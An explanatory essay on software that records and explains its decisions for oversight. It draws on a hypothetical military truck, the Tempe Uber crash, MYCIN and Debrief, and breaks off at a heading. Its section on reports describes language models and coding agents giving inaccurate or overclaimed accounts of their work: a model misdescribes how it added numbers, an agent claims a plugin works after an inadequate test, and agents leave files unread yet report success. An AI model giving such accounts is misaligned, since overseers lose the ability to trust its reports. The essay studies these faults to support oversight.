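# Software that records and explains its own reasoning, and what this offers to oversight

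## What does it mean for software to record its reasoning and report on it?

Software that records its reasoning saves the inputs, intermediate results and final choice while it is making a decision. Software that reports on its reasoning gives a person an account of the decision, usually in words. Many systems do only one of these. The flight recorder on a modern aircraft stores more than a thousand parameters but does not explain them, while a chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer without a record of how it reached that answer.

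In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2017), Langley, Meadows and colleagues wanted robots and other programs that could account for their choices after a long task. Their example was a military robot that carries out a mission and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted a standard for a robot's equivalent of the flight recorder. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for built-in tools that capture a system's perception, reasoning and planning.

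The common aim is oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, question, correct or stop a system. Armed forces have strong reasons to want it, and the US directive on autonomous weapons warns of unanticipated behaviour in complex surroundings. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018), a paper from a research institute that works for the Pentagon, lists four things an explanation lets a military user do: find the cause of a fault, predict what the system will do, learn where it becomes unreliable, and judge how much to trust it.

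### One decision, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an army runs a driverless truck between two supply depots. The truck's laser scanner and camera detect a low, unclear shape in the lane 70 metres ahead. A classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into kinds, gives debris a score of 0.62 and a person 0.31, with the other 0.07 spread over everything else. Another part of the software predicts that the shape will stay where it is.

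A planner then compares three options. The truck has enough ground clearance to drive over debris of this size, so continuing would cost no time, but a safety rule forbids continuing whenever the score for a person exceeds 0.05. Stopping until a remote operator has looked at the pictures would take about 15 minutes. A detour along a farm track would take 4. The planner picks the quickest option that the rule allows, and the truck turns off. Meanwhile the software saves this:

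| Step | Saved data |
|---|---|
| Sensor return | Low shape in lane, 70 m ahead; scan and image |
| Classification | Debris 0.62, person 0.31, other 0.07 |
| Predicted path | Stationary |
| Option: continue | No delay; breaks safety rule (person score above 0.05) |
| Option: stop | 15 minutes; allowed |
| Option: detour | 4 minutes; allowed |
| Choice | Detour |

These lines are a decision record, meaning data saved while a system decides, showing its inputs, intermediate results and choice. Several of them hold intermediate decisions, which are judgements made before the system chooses an action. Neither classing the shape as debris nor predicting that it will lie still directly controls the truck, but a mistake in either can determine what the truck does.

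In March 2018 an Uber test car running the company's own driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's saved data. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it dropped the history of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. The saved classifications showed why the car had barely slowed, which a log of speed and steering alone would not have shown. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's movement history when the classification changes.

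The supply truck also learns from its runs. Suppose a patrol finds that the shape was a torn tarpaulin. The software adjusts its classifier, and a month later a similar shape gets a person score of 0.03, so the truck drives over it. This makes the truck an adaptive system, one whose behaviour changes through learning or self-adjustment after people put it into use. Haugh and colleagues observe that testers have traditionally judged a system as it is today, but learning in the field requires them to predict what it might become. Learning also makes decision records go out of date, since the lines saved in March describe a truck that behaves slightly differently by April.

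### A report can come from the record or from somewhere else

A report is the account of a decision that software gives to a person. The software can assemble it from the decision record, or write it afterwards without using the record. The two kinds of report can look identical, and people easily mistake either one for the record.

A report on the detour, assembled from the record, might read: "The software chose the farm track. The person score was 0.31, above the limit of 0.05, so continuing would have broken the safety rule. The detour added 4 minutes, and stopping would have added 15." A reader who doubts any part can check it against a saved line in the record.

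Now suppose that a separate text generator receives only the camera image, the top-scoring label and the fact that the truck turned off. It produces the sentence "The truck took a detour because debris was blocking the road." This explanation is false. The truck can drive over such debris and would have done so if the person score had been below 0.05, so it took the detour because a person might have been in the road. The explanation is still plausible, because debris did have the highest score, there was something in the road, and a human driver might well have given the same reason. A commander who believed it would send a crew to clear rubble without warning anyone that a person might be lying in the road, and an engineer who believed it would not ask why a tarpaulin scored 0.31 as a person.

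Some researchers have built generators of this sort on purpose. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) used a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, turned the remarks into a grammar, and trained a neural network to translate game positions and moves into similar sentences. On test positions, 69 to 80 percent of the sentences, depending on the map, matched the kind of remark that the grammar assigned to the move. People found the sentences more satisfying than the alternatives, which included a robot that only announced its move and one that displayed numerical scores. But *Rationalization* states that such explanations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". The network had learned how a person would justify a move, so people's satisfaction with its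 sentences is not evidence of how the program chose the move.

Language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, can generate explanations without a specially built explanation generator. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs a further computation with the answer already in its input. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this second computation uses whatever produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Researchers looked inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the correct sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the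 one it had used.

Software's reports on its own reasoning carry information, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, and found that a model's own explanations better predicted its behavior. The paper acknowledges that better prediction does not by itself confirm that an explanation contains the real grounds for a decision. A commander who has to account for one detour needs to know whether the explanation of that detour gives the real grounds.

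A record also doesn't guarantee an honest report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software for a user, tested a plugin's start-up against a mock client in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had run the test, but its claim went beyond what the test established. The truck's report would have the same fault if it called the farm track safe, since the record shows only that the track was quick and that the safety rule allowed it.

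*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that organisations that must answer for their decisions need a record of the reasoning as it occurred, and that a summary produced later cannot replace it. The paper draws on rules for hospitals, content moderators and high-risk AI in Europe.

### What there is to record

How good a record can be depends on what kind of software made the decision. The truck's safety rule is the easy case, because a programmer wrote it explicitly. If the person score exceeds 0.05, the truck must not continue. When the rule fires, the software can save which rule it was, the value it compared and the result. Those three items are the whole reason, apart from the programmer's grounds for choosing 0.05. Haugh and colleagues write that the logic of this type of software has traditionally served as its own explanation, but that people lose the ability to follow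 it as programs grow.

The classifier is a neural network with no hand-written rule for debris. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings are called weights. During training, engineers feed it thousands of labelled pictures, and a procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. When the truck meets the shape, the software can save the picture, the scores and, given enough storage, every number computed in between. None of those numbers is a reason in the way the safety rule is. Haugh and colleagues liken the result to a hunch, and note that many tricky steps separate a list of the weights in one layer from a statement that a system recognises cats by their ears.

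Engineers can still experiment on a saved decision. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) calls for systems that can record the computations behind a decision and replay them, either faithfully or with altered inputs. For example, an engineer could investigate a security camera's false alarm by masking regions of the image and seeing when the alarm signal weakens. For the truck, engineers might blank out a trailing strip of cloth in the image and run the classifier again. If the person score fell from 0.31 to 0.04, the strip would account for most of the score. The experiment needs the exact weights the truck used that day, and a truck that learns may have overwritten them.

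A language model is also a neural network, so all of this applies to it, but it can also write out reasoning on the way to an answer, called a chain of thought, and explain the answer afterward. Both texts are outputs of the model, and researchers have to measure whether they match the underlying computation. People are tempted to treat them as the record of the decision because they are easy to save and pleasant to read.

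When a model acts through other programs, a log of its actions is a more reliable source. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three things that a coding agent leaves behind: the plan it states, the report it writes at the end, and the log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log as each action happens, so the log is a good check on claims about what the agent did. It contains very little about why the agent did it.

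Real systems mix these parts. In the supply truck, a network produces the scores and hand-written rules use them to make the choice, so the record fully explains how the score of 0.31 led to the detour, but not why the network produced that score.

### Three tests

To be useful for oversight, a record or report must be complete enough for the question at hand, faithful, and usable in time.

Whether a record is complete depends largely on whether it includes the options the software rejected. If the truck had saved only the word "detour", nobody could tell whether it had considered stopping. *Brain API* (2026), which presents a system for controlling software agents by policy, tests two kinds of record against six questions an auditor might ask. An ordinary log of requests admitted or rejected was enough to answer two of them. A record that also kept the alternatives and their ranking was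 enough to answer all six, and the researchers could re-derive the choice from that record alone in ten decisions out of ten. The system's designers chose the questions, which makes the result look better, but the gap is plausible.

Standards can leave the same gap. In the draft by Winfield and colleagues, the field for a robot's decision and its reason is optional, so a robot could comply without recording what it decided or why. Recording everything would not solve the problem either, because Haugh and colleagues warn that a full description of a system's internal state is generally too complex to understand. They also warn that too small a selection explains nothing.

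Faithfulness is the degree to which a report names what actually produced the decision. The sentence about debris is unfaithful, and a replay would show this, because the truck would drive on if the debris stayed but the person score were lowered to 0.02. Such checks matter most where a system writes its own account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents given a set of files to review left at least one entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs, and most of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Haugh and colleagues think building a system to report its own reasons is promising, but testers must then verify the reporting as well as the driving, which still requires measuring what happens inside the system.

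How soon an account is needed depends on who will use it. The convoy commander has perhaps a minute to decide whether to send the next truck down the same road, and needs two sentences. An engineer has days, and an accident investigator, who needs the raw scans, has months. Producing an account quickly can also make it less faithful. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), a follow-up to the Frogger work, explicitly trades an accurate view of the program's decision-making for a response in real time. The recorder's design can also get in the way of a quick answer. Winfield and colleagues want data to flow only from the robot into the recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot, and they admit that a robot answering "Why did you just do that?" from its own recorder would break that rule.

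Investigators of the Tempe crash learned far more from the car's data than its operator did at the time. They got a timeline of the car's classifications, accurate to a tenth of a second. The operator in the driving seat, who was looking down for most of the last few seconds before the impact, got a single audible alert 0.2 seconds before it.

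## How did rule-based programs explain their own steps?

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical program made of hand-written rules like the supply truck's safety rule. It advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Members of the project recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations started as a debugging aid, a command that displayed the current rule as program code. They soon realized that showing the same rule in English would help a doctor understand why the program was asking a question. When the project later surveyed 200 physicians, they ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

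### WHY and HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues give Rule 009 as an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it is Neisseria, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis. This certainty factor measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion when they are definitely true. The team built every rule from 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, even a new one, without anyone writing an explanation for it.

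MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it went through the rules that could conclude an identity. One of them, Rule 003, needed the organism's broader category, so finding the category became a new goal. Rule 037 could supply the category, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could settle that, so the program asked the doctor. As it ran, MYCIN saved every goal in a "history tree", an early decision record, along with the questions it had asked, the rules it had tried, and the reason each unsuccessful rule had failed.

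A doctor who didn't see the point of the hospital question could type WHY. MYCIN then explained that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed three facts it had already established: the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection had also not started in hospital, there was evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one level up the tree, to Rule 003 and the organism's identity.

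HOW moved down the tree, towards the evidence. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had reached its conclusion about the oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When asked where it had got the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had ruled something out. A routine looked up the rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them.

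Several rules often supported the same conclusion, so MYCIN had to combine their certainty factors. For two factors *a* and *b* in favour of a conclusion, the combined factor is *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*). The first rule leaves a gap of 1 − *a* below full certainty, and the second closes a share *b* of that gap.

Suppose engineers had written the truck's classifier in MYCIN's style. Rule 12 finds a low shape with a ragged outline and gives 0.6 for debris. Rule 31 finds that the shape is lying still and gives 0.5. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and taking the rules in the other order gives the same result. If an engineer asked how the program knew that the shape was debris, it would print something like this:

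```
The following rules made conclusions about
whether SHAPE-1 is debris:

Rule        Cumulative certainty
RULE012     0.6
RULE031     0.8
```

The engineer could then call up the English text of either rule. A certainty factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. The printout would accurately show how the program reached 0.8, but it would not be evidence that 0.8 was the right number.

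### A recipe without the reasons

Such an explanation is faithful by construction because the displayed sentence and the rule the program runs come from the same stored expression, and the history tree shows which rules ran. If an expert changes a certainty factor from 0.8 to 0.7, the explanation changes too. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts this with "canned text", explanations that programmers write by hand and may not update when they change the code. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity to the system's own reasoning first among nine requirements.

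MYCIN's guarantee had one gap, because its explanation routines could read the rules but not the interpreter, the code that determines which rules to try and when. Programmers had built their own understanding of the interpreter into the routines, so a change to the interpreter could have made some answers false until somebody updated the routines.

Swartout's main complaint was that an accurate account of a program's steps can still leave out the reasons for them. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. When a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75. It could report that step accurately, along with some bookkeeping likely to confuse a doctor, but it couldn't explain the medical reason for it. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from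 its natural pacemaker, digitalis has the same effect, and together they can cause a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the step, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

In 1979 Swartout sat with medical students and fellows as they used the program, and answered their questions himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The program could not give that justification.

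When the MYCIN team tried to use its rules for teaching, they found that students couldn't supply the missing reasons, as experienced doctors often can. Clancey, a member of the team, argues in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only knowledge of those models can support them. The truck's safety rule has the same weakness, since nothing in the software shows why the limit is 0.05 rather than 0.02 or 0.10.

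Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the medical one. He gave the second program the general principle that a patient should get less of a drug if something makes its harmful effects worse. He also gave it medical facts, including that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis can all lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heartbeat. The second program combined these into checks for calcium and potassium, and saved how it had derived them. When a doctor asked why a check was there, the system could look up the derivation.

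In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore extended the idea. They argued that the failure to store design knowledge made programs hard to maintain as well as hard to explain. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of the work that followed. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on one DARPA contract, Paris describes what was missing as a design record. The builder of an ordinary rule-based program combines facts and methods in their head and writes down only the resulting rule.

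Paris illustrates the difference with a program that advises people on their code. An ordinary version would only tell them to replace one command, setq, with another, setf. The version with a design record could add that setf works in more situations, which makes the code easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers would disagree, and thinks the reason matters most then, because it lets them judge the advice for themselves. However, someone has to write down the principles and facts in a form the computer can use, and Paris calls capturing the whole rationale for a system "a daunting task".

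### Questioning simulated pilots and soldiers

A doctor using MYCIN could ask about each of the program's questions as it came up. Fighter pilots usually explain their decisions after landing, and *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that let simulated pilots do the same. The armed forces wanted simulated pilots for training and for trying out tactics, and needed to check that they behaved as people would.

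More than 6,000 rules typically fired during a simulated mission. Debrief did not keep a trace of them all. At each decision it might later have to explain, it saved what had changed in the pilot's picture of the situation, which took several hundred entries per mission. In Johnson's example, the pilot meets an unknown aircraft, confirms that it is hostile and shoots it down. The user then asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief answers in three steps:

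1. It restores the situation as the pilot saw it at that moment.
2. It runs the decision again, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot makes the same choice.
3. It removes facts one at a time and runs the decision again. If the choice changes, the fact mattered.

Debrief needed seven of these reruns with altered facts here. Two showed that the other aircraft was relevant, and five identified which facts about it mattered, such as that it was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief could also report that the pilot might have flown closer in a slightly different situation. If the user asked why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief cited the electronic identification and the confirmation from a radar plane.

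This is stronger evidence than a list of rules, because it tests what the decision depended on. It can still miss causes, and Johnson acknowledges that Debrief might overlook a decision that depended on the absence of something. Removing one fact at a time also fails when either of two facts would have been enough, since the decision stays the same without one of them. Debrief also reused the results of earlier experiments for similar decisions, which is safe only as long as the pilot's rules stay the same.

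US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, though Johnson gives no figures. They kept asking about the beliefs mentioned in its answers, so he added a type of question about those beliefs.

The US Army's training game Full Spectrum Command took a simpler approach. The player commanded about 120 simulated soldiers in a city. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how the game logged every shot, every new unit or task, and every change in the status of a unit or task, producing thousands or tens of thousands of entries per mission. In the review afterwards, the player could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: its mission, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. The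 developers called this feature Explainable AI, a name that DARPA later gave to a research programme.

The game ran no experiments like Debrief's, and it had the gap Swartout had described. It could report that a platoon would secure the area around a building and then assault it, but it could not tell a player why the platoon had to secure the area first, because the developers had stored the order of the steps without the reason for it.

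Early versions also explained what smaller groups of soldiers were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players focused on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. That may be reasonable in a training game, but in a real vehicle it would hide the behaviour that a supervisor most needs to know about.

### Explainable agency

Debrief's pilot and the game's soldiers mostly followed stored knowledge about how to react. Langley and colleagues wanted explanations from systems that make their own plans, carry them out over a long period and revise them as they go. They call this "explainable agency" and say it requires four abilities. To see what these abilities would mean for the truck, suppose the farm track turned out muddy and the detour took 20 minutes instead of 4.

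| The system should be able to | What the truck might report |
|---|---|
| Explain its plan, including the alternatives, its reasons and what it expected from each option | Continuing would have broken the safety rule; the detour should have taken 4 minutes, and stopping 15 |
| Report what it did, in as much detail as people want, and connect it to its goals and inferences | It delivered the load by the farm track; on request, it lists each turn and the reason for it |
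| Explain how events departed from the plan, how it adapted and what would have been better in hindsight | Mud slowed the detour to 20 minutes, so stopping would have been quicker |
| Use concepts that people know | A person might have been lying in the road |

To explain its own steps, a system must represent its choices and the criteria behind them, keep a memory of what it considered and did, and search that memory when someone asks a question. The truck's decision record covers a single choice and stops when the truck turns off, so it could not support the report about the mud.

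In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. They suggest judging future systems partly by how clear people find their explanations and how much people trust them. These are weak tests, because people also liked the Frogger program's explanations, which were not based on how it chose its moves. A better test, which they also suggest, is whether people who have heard the explanations can predict what the system will do next.

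### What learned networks took away

Langley and colleagues also warn that the growing emphasis on statistical learning had made explanation harder. Engineers had good reasons to accept this difficulty. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, point out that nobody can write explicit rules for tasks such as finding cancer in medical images, while collecting examples is much easier. Rule-based programs also did not learn from their mistakes, as neural networks can. But a network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace.

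With the imaginary rule-based classifier, an engineer could see that the outline contributed 0.6 and the stillness 0.5. If the engineer asked why the program hadn't classed the shape as a person, it could show the condition that failed, and the engineer could edit any rule that was wrong. The truck's real classifier has no such rules or conditions to show. Engineers usually correct it with more training, which can also change how it classifies other shapes.

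Debrief's method carries over better to neural networks, because it changes the situation and checks whether the decision changes, without needing to read any rules. But Debrief could remove a fact that already had a name, such as "known hostile", whereas a camera image is made of pixels, and an engineer has to guess which ones to blank out. Later methods for explaining neural networks have tried to avoid this problem.

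The reasons behind the steps are harder to recover. When the medical student asked about the lower dose, Swartout could answer because people had put that step into the program and he knew why. Nobody chose the weights in the truck's classifier one by one, so there is no engineer to ask why they have those values.

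## What must be recorded to trace a decision to its cause?

An investigator with the right data can find out which part of the truck's system failed, even though nobody can explain the weights in its classifier one by one. If the truck hit someone, the cause might be mud on the camera, a classifier that mistook the person for debris, a wrong prediction of where the person would walk, or a planner that ignored the safety rule. The accident would look much the same from outside in all four cases, but each would need a different repair.

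Sparrow, Tate and colleagues set out a way to tell such cases apart in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also published the paper by Haugh and colleagues. They divide a machine's decision-making into perception, which identifies objects from sensor signals; reasoning, which draws conclusions about the objects, such as where they will move; and selection, which picks an action. They avoid calling the last stage "deciding" because software makes decisions in all three. Even in perception, it has to decide whether a signal comes from an object, what kind of object it is and how many there are.

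### Finding the stage that failed

To check perception, testers need the sensor data and the change it produced in the world model. The world model is the system's stored picture of its surroundings and its own state, a database that the other stages read. Testers compare its contents with what was really there, which for the truck means comparing the saved scan and scores with the tarpaulin the patrol found. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this is harder than it sounds, because a machine's world model is usually nothing like a person's and needs to hold only what the mission requires. The truck's model isn't faulty if it omits the tarpaulin's colour.

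If the objects in the world model are right, testers next check the reasoning. For this they need the software's predictions and the objects' later positions. If the truck's software correctly identified a person but predicted that they would stand still, and the next scans show them walking into the lane, the error was in the prediction.

A selection fault is a choice that conflicts with the mission's goals even though the world model is complete and correct. To find one, testers need the world model at the moment of choice, the options with their costs, and the rules in force. If the truck had driven on with a recorded person score of 0.31, the planner would have broken its own rule. If it drove on with a score of 0.03 for what turned out to be a real person, the planner worked correctly and the fault was in perception.

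A bad decision can also come from a world model that is accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that judges its braking only by the grip of its wheels, when the temperature or recent weather would have helped it on ice. The truck's muddy detour, which took 20 minutes instead of 4, could have happened because the world model wrongly listed the farm track as dry or because it had no entry for the surface. In the second case, engineers might have to add a sensor or a weather feed. To tell which happened, they need the saved entries that the planner consulted and a list of everything the world model can represent. The level of detail matters too, since "rain in the past week" is less useful than "rain for the past half hour".

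Engineers cannot tell from the truck's own data whether a classifier failed because of a bad algorithm or bad training data. For that, they need the training pictures, their labels and the training settings. A network trained only on house cats and tigers will probably do badly with cougars, even if its code has no bug. Rare events are harder still, because developers often repeat the few examples they have, and the network can learn the peculiarities of those examples. Holding back some pictures for testing, the usual check, helps less here because the repeated examples make all the test sets look alike. If the truck's training set held only a handful of people lying in the road, most of them under blankets, the network might have learned that loose cloth means a person. Engineers could test this by adding pictures of tarpaulins and retraining the same algorithm. If the person score for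 the shape then fell, the training data were probably the cause.

Engineers can't fix every fault they find. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a radar that detects movement. It should easily pick out a fast vehicle, so if it misses one, something is broken and engineers can fix it. A more sensitive setting catches more slow vehicles but also produces more false alarms from the wind. A parked vehicle may be indistinguishable from its background whatever the engineers do. The truck's limit of 0.05 involves a similar trade-off, because a higher limit would mean fewer detours around tarpaulins but a greater risk of driving over a person.

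### The Tempe crash, stage by stage

Sparrow and colleagues published their paper in June 2018, three months after the Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, when their only sources were news reports. They offered four explanations for the crash, which they called speculative. The software might have taken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It might have misjudged where she was in relation to the road. It might have expected her to be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the response to the driver, because so many of its alarms were false.

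The car's saved data made it possible to check these guesses. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of what the software perceived, predicted and did. The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of that time.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path | None |
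| 5.2 | Unknown object (from the laser scanner, as are all later entries) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
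| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around it; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and partly from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually had the goal of travelling along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed the woman's class, it discarded her earlier positions and had only these goals to use, none of which involved crossing the road. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could have predicted that she would cross only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never classed her as one.

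The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held back the brakes for a second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, preventing the collision would still have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

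None of the four guesses was right on its own. The software misclassified her, but not as litter. It also mispredicted her path, but it predicted that she would stay put or move along the next lane, rather than that she would have finished crossing. It left the response to the operator, but only after failing to detect any danger for more than four seconds. Nothing in the timeline suggests that it misjudged her position. Perception, reasoning and selection all contributed, and Uber later changed all three. The new software combined sensor data differently, allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even when braking could only lessen the impact.

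Even a perfect trace of the software's decision would have left out most of what investigators learned about the operator and Uber. The operator told them that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which operators interacted with the system. But the tablet's log showed no alerts or entries at that time, and records from her phone showed that it was streaming video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

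### When there are no stages to inspect

Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that perception, reasoning and selection do not always separate cleanly. One of them, Tate (2019), describes an extreme case in a later briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* Nvidia's PilotNet turns camera images directly into steering commands and keeps no internal representation of the terrain, so an investigator would find no saved label or predicted path in between. Researchers could still analyse which parts of an image influenced the steering, and they found that it depended mostly on features that mark where the road is not, and hardly at all on the road surface.

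Tate argues that testers need this kind of evidence even about a system that drives well. They can test only a small share of the situations it will meet, so they have to judge from its reasons how it will handle the rest. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, describe a car that has learned to recognise the edge of the road by a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. It would do well in every test on such roads, but on a road beside a cliff it would drive off the edge. Testers who saved data only from failures would have nothing to examine until that happened.

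### Cognitive instrumentation

The Department of Defense guidebook presents cognitive instrumentation as an emerging way for testers to get such evidence. These built-in tools capture data in real time, both in tests and in operation. The data may include sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its environment, and the path by which it reached a decision. Analysts then turn the data into displays that highlight where the system was uncertain or possibly biased. Testers also deliberately change the conditions and watch how the system's internal state responds.

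According to the guidebook, the main benefit is that testers will be able to trace bad behaviour to perception, reasoning or decision-making, and to distinguish coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. This is close to the scheme of Sparrow and colleagues. Other expected benefits are earlier discovery of design problems, better tuning, smoother cooperation between people and machines, and useful data for safety standards.

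The guidebook reports no trials of the method, so these benefits are expectations. It also lists several drawbacks. The tools complicate testing and require specialists, and building them into a system can be expensive. The volume of data may be overwhelming. For AI components such as the truck's classifier, the captured data may still not make the system understandable, so testers may need separate methods for explaining neural networks. The guidebook also says that "resources are lacking" for the method, and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI instead of a working tool.

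### The truck's full decision record

The short record of the truck's detour was enough to explain one choice, but tracing a fault requires more information, including the software version and anything the remote operator did.

| Field | Saved value | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March, 09:14:07.3; record 41,873 | Order of events; missing records |
| Software version | Driving software 4.2; classifier weights of 11 March | Which program to rerun |
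| Inputs | References to laser scan and camera image; speed 10 m/s; track surface: no entry | Sensor faults; gaps in the world model |
| Classifications | Low shape, 70 m ahead: debris 0.62, person 0.31, other 0.07; no change of class in 1.8 seconds | Perception faults |
| Predicted path | Stationary | Reasoning faults |
| Options rejected | Continue: no delay, breaks safety rule (0.31 is above 0.05). Stop: allowed, 15 minutes | Selection faults |
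| Choice | Detour by farm track, 4 minutes expected | What the truck did and expected |
| Operator input | None; operator connected but not consulted | What people knew and did |

The record includes "no change of class in 1.8 seconds" because in the Tempe crash, the switching between classes explained more than any single class did. An engineer investigating the muddy detour would see from "no entry" for the track surface that the world model was incomplete.

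If the truck saves 10 such records a second, at 2 kilobytes each, an eight-hour shift of 28,800 seconds produces

10 × 2 kilobytes × 28,800 = 576,000 kilobytes, or 576 megabytes.

A month of daily shifts would come to about 17 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card. The records are small because they refer to the scans and images without containing them. If the raw sensor data arrive at 100 megabytes a second, the same shift produces

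100 megabytes × 28,800 = 2,880,000 megabytes, or about 2.9 terabytes.

That is 5,000 times as much. The army could keep the small records and throw the raw data away, but then nobody could check whether the shape looked like a person. A common compromise is to hold the latest raw data temporarily and save them permanently only when something happens. If the truck kept the 30 seconds before each detour, hard stop or operator command and the 10 seconds after it, each event would take 4 gigabytes. Some of Volvo's standard recorders in the Tempe car worked similarly, keeping between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact.

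This compromise works only if the truck detects that something has happened. If it classed a person as debris with a score of 0.98 and drove on smoothly, it might delete the only images that could reveal the mistake. Keeping recordings of some randomly chosen stretches of uneventful driving would give engineers a chance of finding such errors. Porter and colleagues suggest recording widely in early tests, when nobody yet knows which data matter, and recording less later. They want the recorder to remain adjustable, because an accident or a software update may make other data important.

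### Time-stamps and replay

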